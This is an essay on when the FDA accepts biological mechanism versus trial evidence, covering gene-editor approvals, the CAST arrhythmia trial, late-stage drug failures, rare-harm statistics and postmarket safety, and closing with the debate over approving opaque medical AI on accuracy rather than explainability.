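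A few recoveries can be strong or weak evidence, depending on the disease's natural history. Suppose the disease is steady, and only 1 in 100 untreated patients would improve markedly within a year. The chance that three unrelated patients would all do so without an effective treatment is 1 in a million. If the disease fluctuates and 1 in 3 untreated patients would improve, the chance is 1 in 27, or almost 4 percent, which misses the usual threshold for a single trial. Three recoveries would therefore be convincing in the steady disease but weak evidence in the fluctuating one, however well scientists understood the gene.

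### Approving the next mutation from laboratory data

Mechanism matters more once the FDA has approved a product. Many gene editors consist of the editing machinery and a short guide molecule that directs it to a stretch of DNA. A company can often aim the product at a different mutation in the same gene by changing only the guide. The FDA proposes that a "highly supported" mechanism could justify adding such a version to an existing approval, even for mutations that no patient in the original trial had. The company would test in the laboratory whether the new version edits its target and makes unwanted edits elsewhere.

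The FDA had already done something similar with an ordinary pill. Ivacaftor (Kalydeco) treats cystic fibrosis by helping a faulty protein carry chloride out of cells. Hundreds of mutations can damage this protein, and some are too rare for a trial. In 2017 the agency expanded the approval from 10 mutations to 33, relying on earlier trials and on tests of cells engineered to carry each mutation. It had good reason to trust the cell tests, because their results had matched patients' responses to mutations already studied in trials.

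Any of the human genome's approximately three billion letters can go wrong. In 2024, Peter Marks, who then headed the FDA's biologics center, joked that gene-editing companies could not come to the agency separately about each one, according to BioSpace's *Plug-and-play gene therapy*.

On October 27, 2026, the FDA issued a second draft that sets out how this could work. A company would propose an "individualized feature space", a set of limits within which the parts of its gene editor may vary, and support it with clinical data. Akin's *FDA Focuses On Individualized Gene Therapy Development* (2026) explains that new versions within the limits could in most cases be added to the approved product on laboratory data alone. The law firm notes that laboratory data suffice only where their relationship to safety and effectiveness in patients is well understood and predictable, and that the FDA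 otherwise expects clinical data.

### Objections to the framework

Holly Fernandez Lynch and Steven Joffe, of the University of Pennsylvania, support the framework for treatments made for one or a few patients but worry about how widely it will be used. Their comment to the agency, Penn LDI's *Refining FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), contrasts the draft's narrow terms with officials' public statements. The draft requires companies to justify not running a randomized trial and to show that the targeted variant is unique to the patient. But in the 2025 article, officials also offered the pathway for common diseases, and Tracy Beth Høeg, then head of the FDA's drug center, said the agency would not limit it to ultra-rare ones.

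The concern is serious because the case for doing without a control group depends on a shortage of patients, which common diseases don't have. A company with a plausible mechanism would then be excused from a trial it could have run. Fernandez Lynch and Joffe also objected to the FDA announcing its plans in a journal article, as critics of the one-trial policy did.

The drug industry trade group BIO asked the FDA to extend the framework beyond individualized products to other serious diseases, according to RAPS's *Pharma industry wants clarity on plausible mechanism program*. BIO's proposal would still limit the framework to cases where the mechanistic rationale is strong and ordinary trials face practical obstacles.

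Patient groups fear that the framework will help too few people. Friends of Cancer Research's *US FDA’s plausible mechanism framework may exclude patients it aims to help* reports their complaint that, for many rare diseases, the course without treatment is not well documented. The groups also want treatments that only slow a disease to qualify. The draft does not exclude such treatments, but the FDA expects robust records of untreated patients when the benefit is not obvious. The groups are probably right that this requirement will shut out some diseases. Relaxing it would be risky, though, because without those records nobody can tell whether a treatment slowed the disease or the disease would have progressed slowly anyway.

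Gentry, Chen and Yu (2026) raise a more basic difficulty, arguing that medicine for a single patient is incompatible with a system built around populations. Doctors use a drug's label to learn what to expect when they treat the next patient, but a treatment made for one child may never have a next patient. The October draft partly addresses this by treating a family of related gene editors as one product, but that doesn't help someone whose mutation is in a gene for which no company has an approved editor.

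The FDA expects to know little about the harms of these products when it approves them and will likely require companies to keep collecting safety data, but Arnold & Porter's lawyers point out that the February draft gives few details. Knowing the intended mechanism is of limited help in predicting harms, because a treatment can correct the right letter of DNA and still provoke a dangerous immune reaction to its delivery particles.

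Neither draft is binding yet. The comment period on the February draft closed on April 27, and the FDA still listed it as a draft in June. Diamantas's July letter said the 2025 article was not a statement of policy, but the draft guidance is a separate document. The comment period on the October draft ran until November 27. The agency has also started a Rare Disease Framework Initiative to make its reviewers more consistent and is taking comments until December 11, according to Legal 500's *FDA Signals A "Fit-for-Purpose" Era For Rare Disease Developers* (2026).

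### Does the FDA ask for mechanism only when trials are impossible?

The Animal Rule and the treatment of KJ suggest that the FDA falls back on mechanism when nobody can run an ordinary trial. The other cases fit this pattern less well.

| Situation | What someone must understand | What this helps to replace | Could the company run the missing trial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal Rule | How the substance harms people and how the product prevents it | Trials of effectiveness in people | No, it would be unethical or infeasible |
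| Individualized therapy | What causes the disease and how the therapy corrects it | A randomized control group | No, there are too few patients |
| New version of an approved gene editor | How laboratory results predict effects in patients | A clinical study of that version | Usually not |
| Biosimilar | The original's mechanism, if known | Most of the original's trials | Yes |
| Confirmatory evidence | How the drug acts on the disease | A second pivotal trial | Often |
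| Accelerated approval | How the marker relates to the disease | Proof of benefit before approval | Usually, but it would take longer |

In the bottom half of the table, companies could usually run the trial, but it would be slow or expensive, or would repeat work already done. Biogen had even run the relevant trials of aducanumab, and the FDA turned to the causal argument when the results conflicted.

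In all six cases, the FDA has evidence about one thing and must decide about another. It has results from monkeys and must decide about people, or it has a brain scan and must decide about memory. With a biosimilar, it has trials of the original product, and with a new gene editor, it has results from patients with a different mutation. Even with a single pivotal trial, it must judge whether the result would recur. Knowing the mechanism gives reviewers a reason to expect the finding to carry over.

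In each of these cases, the FDA requires evidence of effect as well as a mechanism. The Animal Rule requires controlled experiments, and patients given an individualized therapy must improve. A new version of a gene editor comes closest to approval on mechanism alone, since the company may not have tested that version in anyone, but approval would still depend on clinical results from related versions.

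The legal force of the demand also varies. Only the Animal Rule requires scientists to understand the mechanism before the FDA can approve the product. The biosimilar law waives this requirement when the mechanism is unknown. For accelerated approval and confirmatory evidence, the FDA decides how much biological understanding is enough, and a company with a weak explanation can still try to persuade the agency with better results in patients.

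## What trials catch and what they miss

Regulators prefer results in patients to explanations partly because some treatments with a convincing rationale have turned out to kill people. The best-documented case concerns heart drugs that American doctors prescribed widely in the 1980s.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many heart attack survivors have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Those who have them often are more likely to die suddenly, usually when the ventricles lose their rhythm and the heart stops pumping blood. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppress the extra beats by blocking channels that let sodium into heart muscle cells. Doctors reasoned that if the beats led to sudden death, suppressing them would save lives. The FDA approved both drugs in the mid-1980s on evidence that they suppressed arrhythmias (abnormal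 heart rhythms), and doctors also gave them to heart attack survivors who had few or no symptoms.

Nobody had shown that these patients lived longer. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a federal research agency, had started a pilot study in 1982. It compared four drugs with placebo in 500 patients, too few to reveal an effect on deaths, according to Veeva's registry entry *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*.

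A smaller British trial, run in 1980 but not published until 1993, had already produced a warning. Its investigators gave 95 people with suspected heart attacks either a placebo or lorcainide, a related drug. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* reports that in the sixth week, 2 of the 24 lorcainide patients still available for testing had severe arrhythmias, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. But by then 9 patients on lorcainide had died, and only 1 on placebo had. The investigators concluded that lorcainide was effective against arrhythmias and said they had not designed the trial to measure survival.

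The institute's full trial, known as CAST, enrolled heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and mild symptoms or none. The *Preliminary report* (1989) describes the design. The investigators first gave every patient encainide, flecainide or a third drug, moricizine, and checked whether the extra beats subsided. This first phase had enrolled 2,309 patients by March 30, 1989. A drug had suppressed the beats in 1,727 of them, or 75 percent, and the investigators randomly assigned these patients to that drug or a placebo.

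This design favored the drugs. Every patient in the comparison had already responded as the theory required, and anyone who died during the first phase never entered the comparison. Even so, after an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7 percent), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0 percent). The investigators stopped this part of the trial. Their complete count, published later, was slightly higher:

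| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart conditions | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

One year after random assignment, 90 percent of the patients on active drugs were alive, compared with 95 percent on placebo, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010). That is about one extra death for every 20 patients treated for a year.

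Moricizine seemed less dangerous at first, so the investigators kept testing it. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) explains that they changed the enrollment rules to select patients more likely to have serious arrhythmias. They stopped that trial too, in 1991. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who did not receive it.

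When the investigators published the complete count, they still did not know how encainide and flecainide had caused the extra deaths, but doctors could stop prescribing the drugs to these patients. Earlier controlled trials had correctly shown that the drugs suppressed arrhythmias, but those trials measured heartbeats, a surrogate endpoint, and the effect on survival was only inferred from the theory. CAST therefore doesn't show that a controlled trial is always better than an explanation.

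### Twenty-two products that failed late

The FDA published *22 Case Studies Where Phase 2 and Phase 3 Trials Had Divergent Results* (2017) to show that surprises like the one in CAST occur in many fields. A phase 2 trial usually has a few hundred patients and often measures laboratory values. A phase 3 trial typically has 300 to 3,000, lasts longer, and generally measures how patients feel, function or survive. In all 22 cases, a drug, vaccine or device did well in phase 2, but phase 3 failed to confirm its effectiveness (14 cases), its safety (one case) or both (seven cases).

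Pfizer reportedly spent more than $800 million on one of the drugs, torcetrapib. It blocks a protein that transfers cholesterol from HDL particles to LDL particles in the blood. People with high HDL cholesterol tend to have less heart disease, and people with high LDL cholesterol tend to have more, so a drug that raised HDL and lowered LDL seemed ideal. In a phase 3 trial with over 15,000 patients, torcetrapib did both. But patients who took it were 25 percent more likely than those on placebo to have a major cardiac event, such as a heart attack, and 58 percent more likely to die. Their blood pressure also rose, as it sometimes had in phase 2.

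Eli Lilly's semagacestat blocks an enzyme that helps produce amyloid-beta, the protein in the plaques that aducanumab removes. It lowered amyloid-beta in patients' blood. In a trial of more than 1,500 people with Alzheimer's disease, those on semagacestat declined faster than those on placebo and had at least twice the risk of skin cancer.

Phase 2 results can mislead even when researchers measure what matters to patients. Factor VIIa, a clotting protein, already helped people with hemophilia, so researchers tried it in patients with bleeding in the brain. In a phase 2 trial with 399 patients, it reduced bleeding and deaths. In the phase 3 trial, with nearly 850 patients, it again reduced bleeding, but about 20 percent of patients died with or without it, and more of the treated patients developed harmful clots. The 22 also include lithium as a treatment for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis,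 a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement.

The FDA concludes from these cases that a drug's presumed mechanism does not necessarily predict its effect on patients. The cases support this, but they can't show how often a good explanation fails, because officials picked them from a larger pool as illustrations. *Failure of Investigational Drugs in Late-Stage Clinical Development* reports that roughly half of the drugs that reach late-stage trials fail.

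Some of the 22 failures also had little to do with biology. Pfizer retracted the phase 2 report on its cancer drug figitumumab after discovering that tumor shrinkage had not been confirmed in some of the patients counted as responding. A skin patch for nerve pain in people with HIV succeeded in one controlled trial and failed in another of similar design, which could happen by chance alone.

Counts of failures are also hard to interpret because companies seldom pay for a phase 3 trial unless they have a plausible account of how the drug works. Most drugs that succeed therefore have such an account, as do most that fail. To find out whether biological knowledge improves a drug's chances, researchers must compare drugs with and without a particular kind of support.

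### Drugs with genetic support

*Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison using genetics. A drug has genetic support if variants of the gene for its target protein are associated with the disease it treats, or with a very similar condition. The researchers listed 29,476 pairs of targets and diseases that companies had pursued since 2000. They checked these against a database of links between genes and human traits, and found genetic support for 2,166 (7.3 percent).

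Among programs that reached human testing, those with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to produce a marketed drug. The ratio was 3.7 when the evidence came from a catalog of mostly single-gene disorders, where researchers can be more confident which gene is responsible. Genetic support made the most difference in phases 2 and 3, when companies test whether a drug works.

About 10 percent of programs that begin human trials reach the market. A ratio of 2.6 therefore implies a success rate of about 9 percent without genetic support and a little under 25 percent with it. Genetic support thus roughly triples the odds of success, whereas passing one trial in the earlier example multiplied a drug's odds of being effective by 36. The two figures measure different things, since an effective drug can fail for commercial reasons. Still, genetic support seems useful for choosing which drugs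 to test but a poor substitute for testing them.

The main doubt about the figure of 2.6 is that a drug's success may have produced the genetic evidence, by leading scientists to study its target more closely. Minikel and colleagues acknowledge that scientists found most of the genetic support retrospectively. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, checked whether genetic evidence also predicted later approvals. It did for single-gene disorders, which suggests that the association is at least partly real. *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* reports that genetic support was less common among trials that stopped early.

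Genetic evidence probably predicts success better than most biological arguments because it also comes from outcomes in people. Inheritance assigns gene variants largely at random, so comparing people with different variants resembles a trial that has run since birth. It can show that changing a protein changes the risk of disease even if nobody knows the steps in between. Researchers later made such a comparison for HDL cholesterol and found that people with a variant that raises it had no fewer heart attacks. This finding would have been a useful warning before the torcetrapib trial.

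### Applying a result to other patients

A trial measures what happened to the people in it, at the doses they took. Doctors then have to decide whether the result holds for someone older, heavier or sicker. They faced this problem after CAST. The 2026 review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* accepts the boxed warning against flecainide for people who have had a heart attack and whose heart pumps weakly. But it argues that doctors also avoided the drug in many other heart conditions, such as inherited diseases of the heart muscle, without direct evidence of harm.

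Flecainide also treats arrhythmias that start above the ventricles, often in people with otherwise healthy hearts. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* describes a comparison of 236 such patients on flecainide with 154 patients from a research clinic. Survival over six years did not differ significantly between the groups, and the review concludes that the mortality findings from CAST don't apply to these patients. That conclusion is too strong, because the groups were small and not randomly assigned. Doctors who prescribe flecainide to these patients also rely on a biological argument that the drug is dangerous mainly where scarring or poor blood supply has damaged the heart muscle.

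Biological knowledge also helps set doses. Aronson, La Caze and colleagues (2018), in *The use of mechanistic evidence in drug approval*, give the example of enoxaparin, which prevents blood clots. Doctors usually set the dose by body weight, but how quickly a patient clears the drug depends more on lean weight (weight without fat). The difference hardly matters in the relatively lean patients who often enroll in trials, but an obese patient dosed by total weight may get too much and bleed. A doctor who knows how the body eliminates enoxaparin can anticipate this without a separate trial in obese patients.

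Researchers can also go wrong when they use biology to explain a trial's result after the fact. Dalcetrapib, a drug similar to torcetrapib, raised HDL cholesterol but did not prevent heart attacks or strokes in a trial with 15,871 patients. When researchers then examined the patients' genes, they found that patients with one version of a certain gene had 39 percent fewer cardiovascular events on the drug, while patients with another version had 27 percent more. The company ran a new trial with about 6,100 patients, all with the favorable version. In that trial, reported in 2022, 9.5 percent of patients on dalcetrapib and 10.6 percent on placebo had a cardiovascular event, a difference that chance could easily explain. The drug may have a small benefit in this group, but the 39 percent figure almost certainly overstated it.

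### What philosophers disagree about

Philosophers of medicine have used cases like these to argue about what it takes to establish that a treatment works. In 2011, Jeremy Howick published a qualified defense of mechanistic reasoning, by which he meant inferring from how a treatment acts that it will help patients. He thought this inference usually fails either because scientists know only part of the mechanism or because they know it well but overlook how unpredictably the body responds to interference.

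Howick nevertheless accepted mechanistic reasoning as evidence when scientists know every important link between the treatment and an outcome patients care about, and have allowed for that unpredictability. The doctors who prescribed encainide could not meet this condition, because they knew that the drug suppressed extra beats but only assumed that this would prevent deaths. The FDA's example of replacing a missing clotting factor comes much closer to meeting it.

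According to *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, the philosopher Bennett Holman regards the arrhythmia case as an instance of massive bias by the companies that paid for the research. He concludes that it doesn't sufficiently support Howick's preference for statistical evidence over mechanisms. His point has some force, since a sponsor can distort either kind of evidence. But CAST corrected the error by counting deaths, and a count of deaths in a blinded trial is harder for a sponsor to bias than an argument about what extra heartbeats mean.

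In 2007, Federica Russo and Jon Williamson defended a more demanding position, now called the Russo-Williamson thesis. It holds that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally requires evidence both that the supposed cause and effect are correlated and that some mechanism links them. A correlation alone may be due to chance, bias or a third factor, and a mechanism may be too weak to matter or be cancelled out by another.

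The thesis does not rule out drugs like lithium, because it requires only evidence that a mechanism exists, not a description of it. Aronson and colleagues, who include Williamson, accept that an ideal trial would provide this evidence directly. If a large, perfectly randomized trial finds a strong effect, something in the drug must be producing it.

Opponents can reply that the second requirement then adds little, since a good trial satisfies both. They also point to the harm that demanding explanations can do. In Vienna in 1847, the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis made medical staff wash their hands in a chlorine solution before examining women in labor. The death rate among mothers on his ward fell from 18 percent in April to about 2 percent in June. Many colleagues rejected his findings, partly because he could not explain to their satisfaction how hands carried the disease. Other critics add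 that weighing both kinds of evidence would raise a regulator's costs and give companies more opportunities to argue for a weak drug.

Aronson and colleagues argue that real trials are imperfect, so knowing a drug's mechanism can still change what a careful reader concludes from them. They discuss quetiapine, a schizophrenia drug that companies also tested against depression. The trials met the accepted standard, which compares patients' total scores on a symptom questionnaire that includes poor sleep. Quetiapine is strongly sedating, and it improved sleep far more than any other symptom. It also appeared to work within a week, sooner than expected for an antidepressant. Some of its measured benefit may therefore have come from sedation.

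Their modest recommendation is that officials analyze evidence about mechanisms in advance and present it to approval committees along with the trial results. At present, they say, this evidence mostly comes up in discussion, as the opinion of whichever experts are in the room. They don't propose refusing drugs that nobody can explain. So the two sides disagree less about approval than it first appears, since both would accept a strong effect in a good trial.

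### Harms too rare for a trial

Trials are much better at measuring common benefits than at finding rare harms. A simple calculation called the rule of three estimates how common a harm could be even if no one in the trial experienced it.

Suppose a drug causes a certain injury in a fraction p of patients. Each patient escapes it with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all n patients in a trial escape is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the investigators see no injuries, they can ask how high the risk could be before such a result would become surprising. By convention, this is the risk at which it would happen only 5 percent of the time:

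(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), and ln(0.05) is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So n × p is about 3, and the upper bound on the risk is about 3/n.

If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers the injury, the 95% upper bound on the injury rate is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. If a million people later take the drug, the trial result is compatible with anywhere from zero to 1,000 injuries.

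| Patients who took the drug, none injured | Upper bound on the risk | Chance of seeing no injuries if the true risk is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 74% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | Less than 0.01% |

Only patients who receive the drug count toward n. If half of 3,000 participants take a placebo, the bound doubles to 1 in 500. Most pivotal trials enroll fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist, a medical magazine. The rule also works only if the patients resemble those who will later use the drug and the injury appears before the trial ends. A cancer that takes ten years to develop will not show up in a six-month trial of any size.

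The calculation applies to injuries so rare without the drug that a single case would attract attention. An increase in a common illness is harder to detect. Suppose 1 percent of patients would have a heart attack anyway and the drug raises this to 1.2 percent. That is 2 extra heart attacks per 1,000 patients, but a trial would need over 40,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

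Merck's painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) caused a larger increase of this kind. The FDA approved it in 1999. In a trial with about 8,000 arthritis patients, reported in 2000, those on rofecoxib had several times as many heart attacks as those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck suggested that naproxen had protected the heart, and because the trial had no placebo group, nobody could rule this out. But pharmacologists had already found that drugs like rofecoxib reduce the body's production of prostacyclin, which helps prevent clots, and had warned that this might be dangerous. A placebo-controlled trial settled the question in 2004. Of about 1,290 patients on rofecoxib, 46 had a heart attack, stroke or other clotting event, compared with 26 of about 1,300 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug that September.

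In this case, people who took the mechanism seriously would have been right four years earlier. Some drugs also disturb the heart's rhythm by blocking a particular potassium channel, so drug companies now routinely test in the laboratory whether new compounds block it before large numbers of people take them. But companies can only screen this way for harms whose mechanism is already known.

### What emerges after approval

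Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, measured how often serious problems emerge after approval. They followed all 222 new drugs and biologics that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. They counted safety withdrawals, new boxed warnings, and safety communications (public FDA alerts about a risk). Of the 222 products, 71, or 32 percent, had at least one safety event. There were 123 events in total: 61 boxed warnings, 59 communications and 3 withdrawals. Among the affected products, half had their first event more than 4.2 years after approval.

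A safety event does not mean the FDA was wrong to approve the drug. Most of the drugs stayed on the market with a new warning, and doctors could then use them more carefully. But the count includes only problems that somebody noticed.

Psychiatric drugs had safety events at nearly four times the rate of other products, after Downing and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics. Scientists understand little about how many psychiatric drugs work, but the study did not compare drugs by how well they were understood, so it cannot show whether poorly understood drugs are more dangerous. The FDA also issued some warnings in those years for whole classes of psychiatric drugs at once, which would raise their rate. One such warning was about suicidal thoughts in young people taking antidepressants.

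Drugs with accelerated approval had about twice the rate of events. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* looked at 52 cancer drugs given accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020 and found that 36 (69 percent) later had a safety action. That share isn't comparable with the 32 percent, because it includes ordinary warnings on the label. Only 6 of the drugs received a new boxed warning, and 2 left the market for safety reasons.

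The FDA learns about many of these problems from doctors and patients, who may report a suspected side effect. If a company receives a report of one that is serious and unexpected, it must pass it on within 15 days. The reports can reveal an unusual injury that no trial was large enough to find. They are less useful for common illnesses, since a doctor whose patient has a heart attack may not suspect a painkiller. Many injuries also go unreported, and the reports do not show how many people took the drug without harm. To estimate a risk, the FDA also uses insurance and medical records covering millions of patients, or has the company run a study.

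### The studies that companies owe

The FDA requires companies to carry out some studies after a drug is approved, which it calls postmarketing requirements. Studies that a company only agrees to do are called postmarketing commitments. According to FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms*, the agency can require studies of serious risks (under a 2007 law), studies in children, and follow-up studies after an accelerated approval or an approval under the Animal Rule. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* reports that 97 of the 110 new products approved from 2009 through 2012 had at least one postmarketing requirement at the time of approval.

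For years FDA did not reliably know which studies companies had done. According to its *Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments*, the agency's records in 2007 listed 63 percent of the open requirements and commitments as not yet begun, but a consulting firm checked them and found the true share was 14 percent. Companies had already submitted a final report for 36 percent.

The latest figures, published in April 2026, are for the end of September 2024. *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 1,147 of 1,636 open requirements, or 70 percent, were on schedule. This percentage is less reassuring than it sounds, because a study counts as on schedule if its start date hasn't arrived yet. That was the case for 87 percent of the 252 requirements set in fiscal year 2024.

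Older requirements give a better picture of what companies finish. The FDA set 316 in fiscal year 2018. About six years later, companies had fulfilled 112, or 35 percent, and were behind the original schedule on another 75, or 24 percent. The rest were still open for other reasons, or the FDA had released the company from the obligation, for instance because the study was no longer feasible. Companies fulfilled 69 of the 100 voluntary commitments from that year. The required studies may be larger or harder to complete, so the higher rate for commitments doesn't show that companies take voluntary promises more seriously.

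Companies must also send the FDA a yearly progress report. Of 750 reports due in fiscal year 2024, 583 arrived on time, 66 arrived late and 101 had not arrived by the end of the year. The agency can take enforcement action against a company that misses a deadline without good cause.

If a study shows that a drug is dangerous or does not work, the company often withdraws it voluntarily, as Merck did with rofecoxib. If the company refuses, the dispute can take years. Makena, a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth, received accelerated approval in 2011, with its mechanism listed as unknown on the label. In 2019, the required follow-up trial of about 1,700 women found that 11 percent of those on Makena gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5 percent on placebo, a difference easily explained by chance. The FDA's drug center proposed withdrawal in 2020, but the company contested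 it, and doctors could still prescribe Makena until April 2023.

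## The argument from opaque drugs to opaque medical AI

The FDA regulates medical devices as well as drugs, and devices include software that looks for tumors on scans or predicts which patients will get worse. Many of these programs are neural networks that nobody can fully explain. The drug precedent applies to them more directly than to any other AI, because the FDA regulates both and researchers can check the software's answers against what happened to patients.

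The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, describes the precedent in simple terms. Society decided long ago that people may use drugs nobody completely understands, and it manages the risk by requiring thorough tests before sale. Applied to medical AI, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Doctors rightly use some drugs whose mechanism nobody knows.
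2. What justifies them is evidence from proper tests that the drugs help patients.
3. Researchers can test medical AI in the same way.
4. Therefore, a regulator should not make an explanation a condition of approving medical AI.

Someone who accepts the conclusion can still think that explanations are useful and that researchers should look for them.

### London's case for accuracy

The philosopher Alex John London gave the argument its best-known form in 2019. He contrasts medicine with structural engineering. Engineers can explain why a bridge will hold because they know nearly all the relevant causes and can calculate their effects. Doctors seldom know that much. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone could explain how it relieved pain, and they still can't explain why lithium works. London borrows Aristotle's idea that when people lack a full theory, knowing what works is more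 useful than knowing general principles.

He adds that doctors have harmed patients by trusting theories too much. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, because they believed this would make the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed they were wrong. Later, doctors gave women with advanced breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a bone marrow transplant, based on another theory that turned out to be false.

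London then considers what patients lose if a regulator insists on simple models because they can be explained. Some patients will die if the simple model misses tumors that an opaque one would find. He argues that a blanket preference for simpler models is "a lethal prejudice" unless something offsets that loss.

He sets strict conditions for using opaque models. A regulator should limit each model to the tasks developers have tested it on, much as the FDA approves a drug for an indication. Developers should use data from varied settings and look for circumstances in which the model becomes inaccurate. Before doctors rely on a model, researchers should compare it with ordinary care in prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time instead of using old records, and measure outcomes that matter to patients. Hospitals should then keep checking its accuracy.

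Researchers can meet these conditions without knowing how a model recognizes a tumor. In a Swedish trial called MASAI, more than 100,000 women were randomly assigned to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening that used an AI model to decide which scans needed a second reader. Screening with AI detected 29 percent more cancers, and radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings. Finding more cancers doesn't always help patients, since some would never have caused harm. But the researchers also counted the cancers that appeared between screenings, which are often the dangerous ones, and found no increase in the AI group.

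### Why a test of a model may not carry over

Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 papers on whether medical AI must be explainable. They found no consensus and no shift in opinion over time. Some of the papers criticize the comparison between medical AI and drugs.

Chan argues that lithium is a poor parallel for opaque medical AI. A doctor who prescribes lithium doesn't know how it acts in the brain but knows the reasons for prescribing it. If the patient belongs to a group that hardly appeared in the trials, the doctor can choose something else. With an opaque model, the doctor doesn't know which facts about the patient produced the recommendation. Blackman and Veerapen reply that the doctor can still compare the patient with the people whose data trained the model. This reply is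 fair if the developer has disclosed who those people were.

Grote raises the harder problem that a model's accuracy can fall sharply in another hospital in the same city, whereas researchers often assume that a drug's effect in a trial will hold elsewhere. His example is a model for detecting diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, that had outperformed specialists during development. At a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting produced many images that the model couldn't grade.

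A pill contains the same molecule in every clinic and acts on bodies that are broadly alike, but a medical AI model's performance also depends on cameras, record-keeping and local habits, which vary. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested a widely used model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on their own hospital's patients. It missed about two-thirds of the cases and was much less accurate than its developer had reported.

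Blackman and Veerapen answer that models fail in new hospitals because of poor data and development, and that a model with a sensible explanation can fail there too. They are right that an explanation would not guarantee good results. Still, one successful trial of a model proves less than one successful trial of a drug. Without a known mechanism that gives reason to expect the same result elsewhere, an AI developer has to test in more places.

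### What an explanation can reveal

The most cited example in favor of explanations comes from Rich Caruana and his colleagues, who described models that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. The models learned to predict a lower risk for patients with asthma, who had died less often in the records only because doctors had sent them straight to intensive care. Some of these patients might have died if a hospital had relied on the models and sent them home. The researchers noticed the pattern in a model simple enough to read, and preferred a readable model to a more accurate neural network in which similar mistakes might have gone unnoticed.

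London replies that the model correctly predicted who would die under ordinary care. The error was using it to decide who needed care, a different question that nobody had tested. He would restrict each model to the question it has been shown to answer accurately. This would work if developers and hospitals kept to the restriction. But a trial in which the model chose whom to admit would have revealed the danger only after patients were harmed, whereas the researchers found it by reading the model. An explanation can therefore serve as a simple safety check before a trial, like the laboratory tests that screen drugs for effects on heart rhythm.

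Large neural networks are much harder to interpret, so developers often use post hoc explanations, which a second program computes after the model has given its answer. For an X-ray, the explanation is usually a saliency map, which colors the parts of the image that most influenced the result.

In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi and her colleagues Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that current methods for explaining a model's output give doctors false reassurance about individual decisions. Suppose a map of the pixels that influenced a model highlights the lower left lung of a patient with pneumonia. The map doesn't show whether the model responded to the infection or to something irrelevant in the same place, but a doctor will naturally assume it was the infection. The three researchers recommended testing models thoroughly instead. They support London's conclusion because they doubt that the available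 explanations are reliable enough, whereas he thinks accuracy matters more than explanation.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) reviews the evidence for this criticism before answering it. In one study, post hoc methods produced convincing explanations even for untrained models. In others, explanations made people more likely to accept a computer's advice uncritically, or made the person and the model perform worse together than without them.

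But Hatherley and colleagues also cite an experiment in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when they saw saliency maps along with the AI's predictions. The maps helped them follow correct predictions and overrule wrong ones. Hatherley and colleagues also point out that doctors' explanations often don't match how they reached a judgment, and that colleagues rely on those explanations anyway.

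These results conflict, so a regulator cannot assume that adding an explanation makes a model safer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns that a persuasive explanation may raise doctors' trust without helping them spot errors. If the FDA required only an explanation, companies could comply with a colorful map that misleads doctors. A better rule would require testing the doctor, the model and the explanation together.

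It is also unclear how much accuracy medical AI would lose if regulators allowed only explainable models. Blackman and Veerapen argue that the best explainable model cannot be more accurate than the best model overall, because explainable models are a subset of all possible models. This is mathematically correct, but no developer has the best possible model. Developers choose among the models they have built with limited data, and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that simple models often do as well as complex ones and hold up better in new settings. The loss must therefore be measured separately for each task.

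### Intellectual debt

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, accepts that taking an unexplained drug can be sensible, but he worries about what happens as unexplained tools multiply. In *Intellectual Debt* (2019), he uses the title phrase for what people owe when they accept answers without finding out why they are right. His opening example is modafinil's label, which states that the drug's mechanism is unknown. Researchers sometimes find the explanation later, as they did with aspirin, and sometimes they never do.

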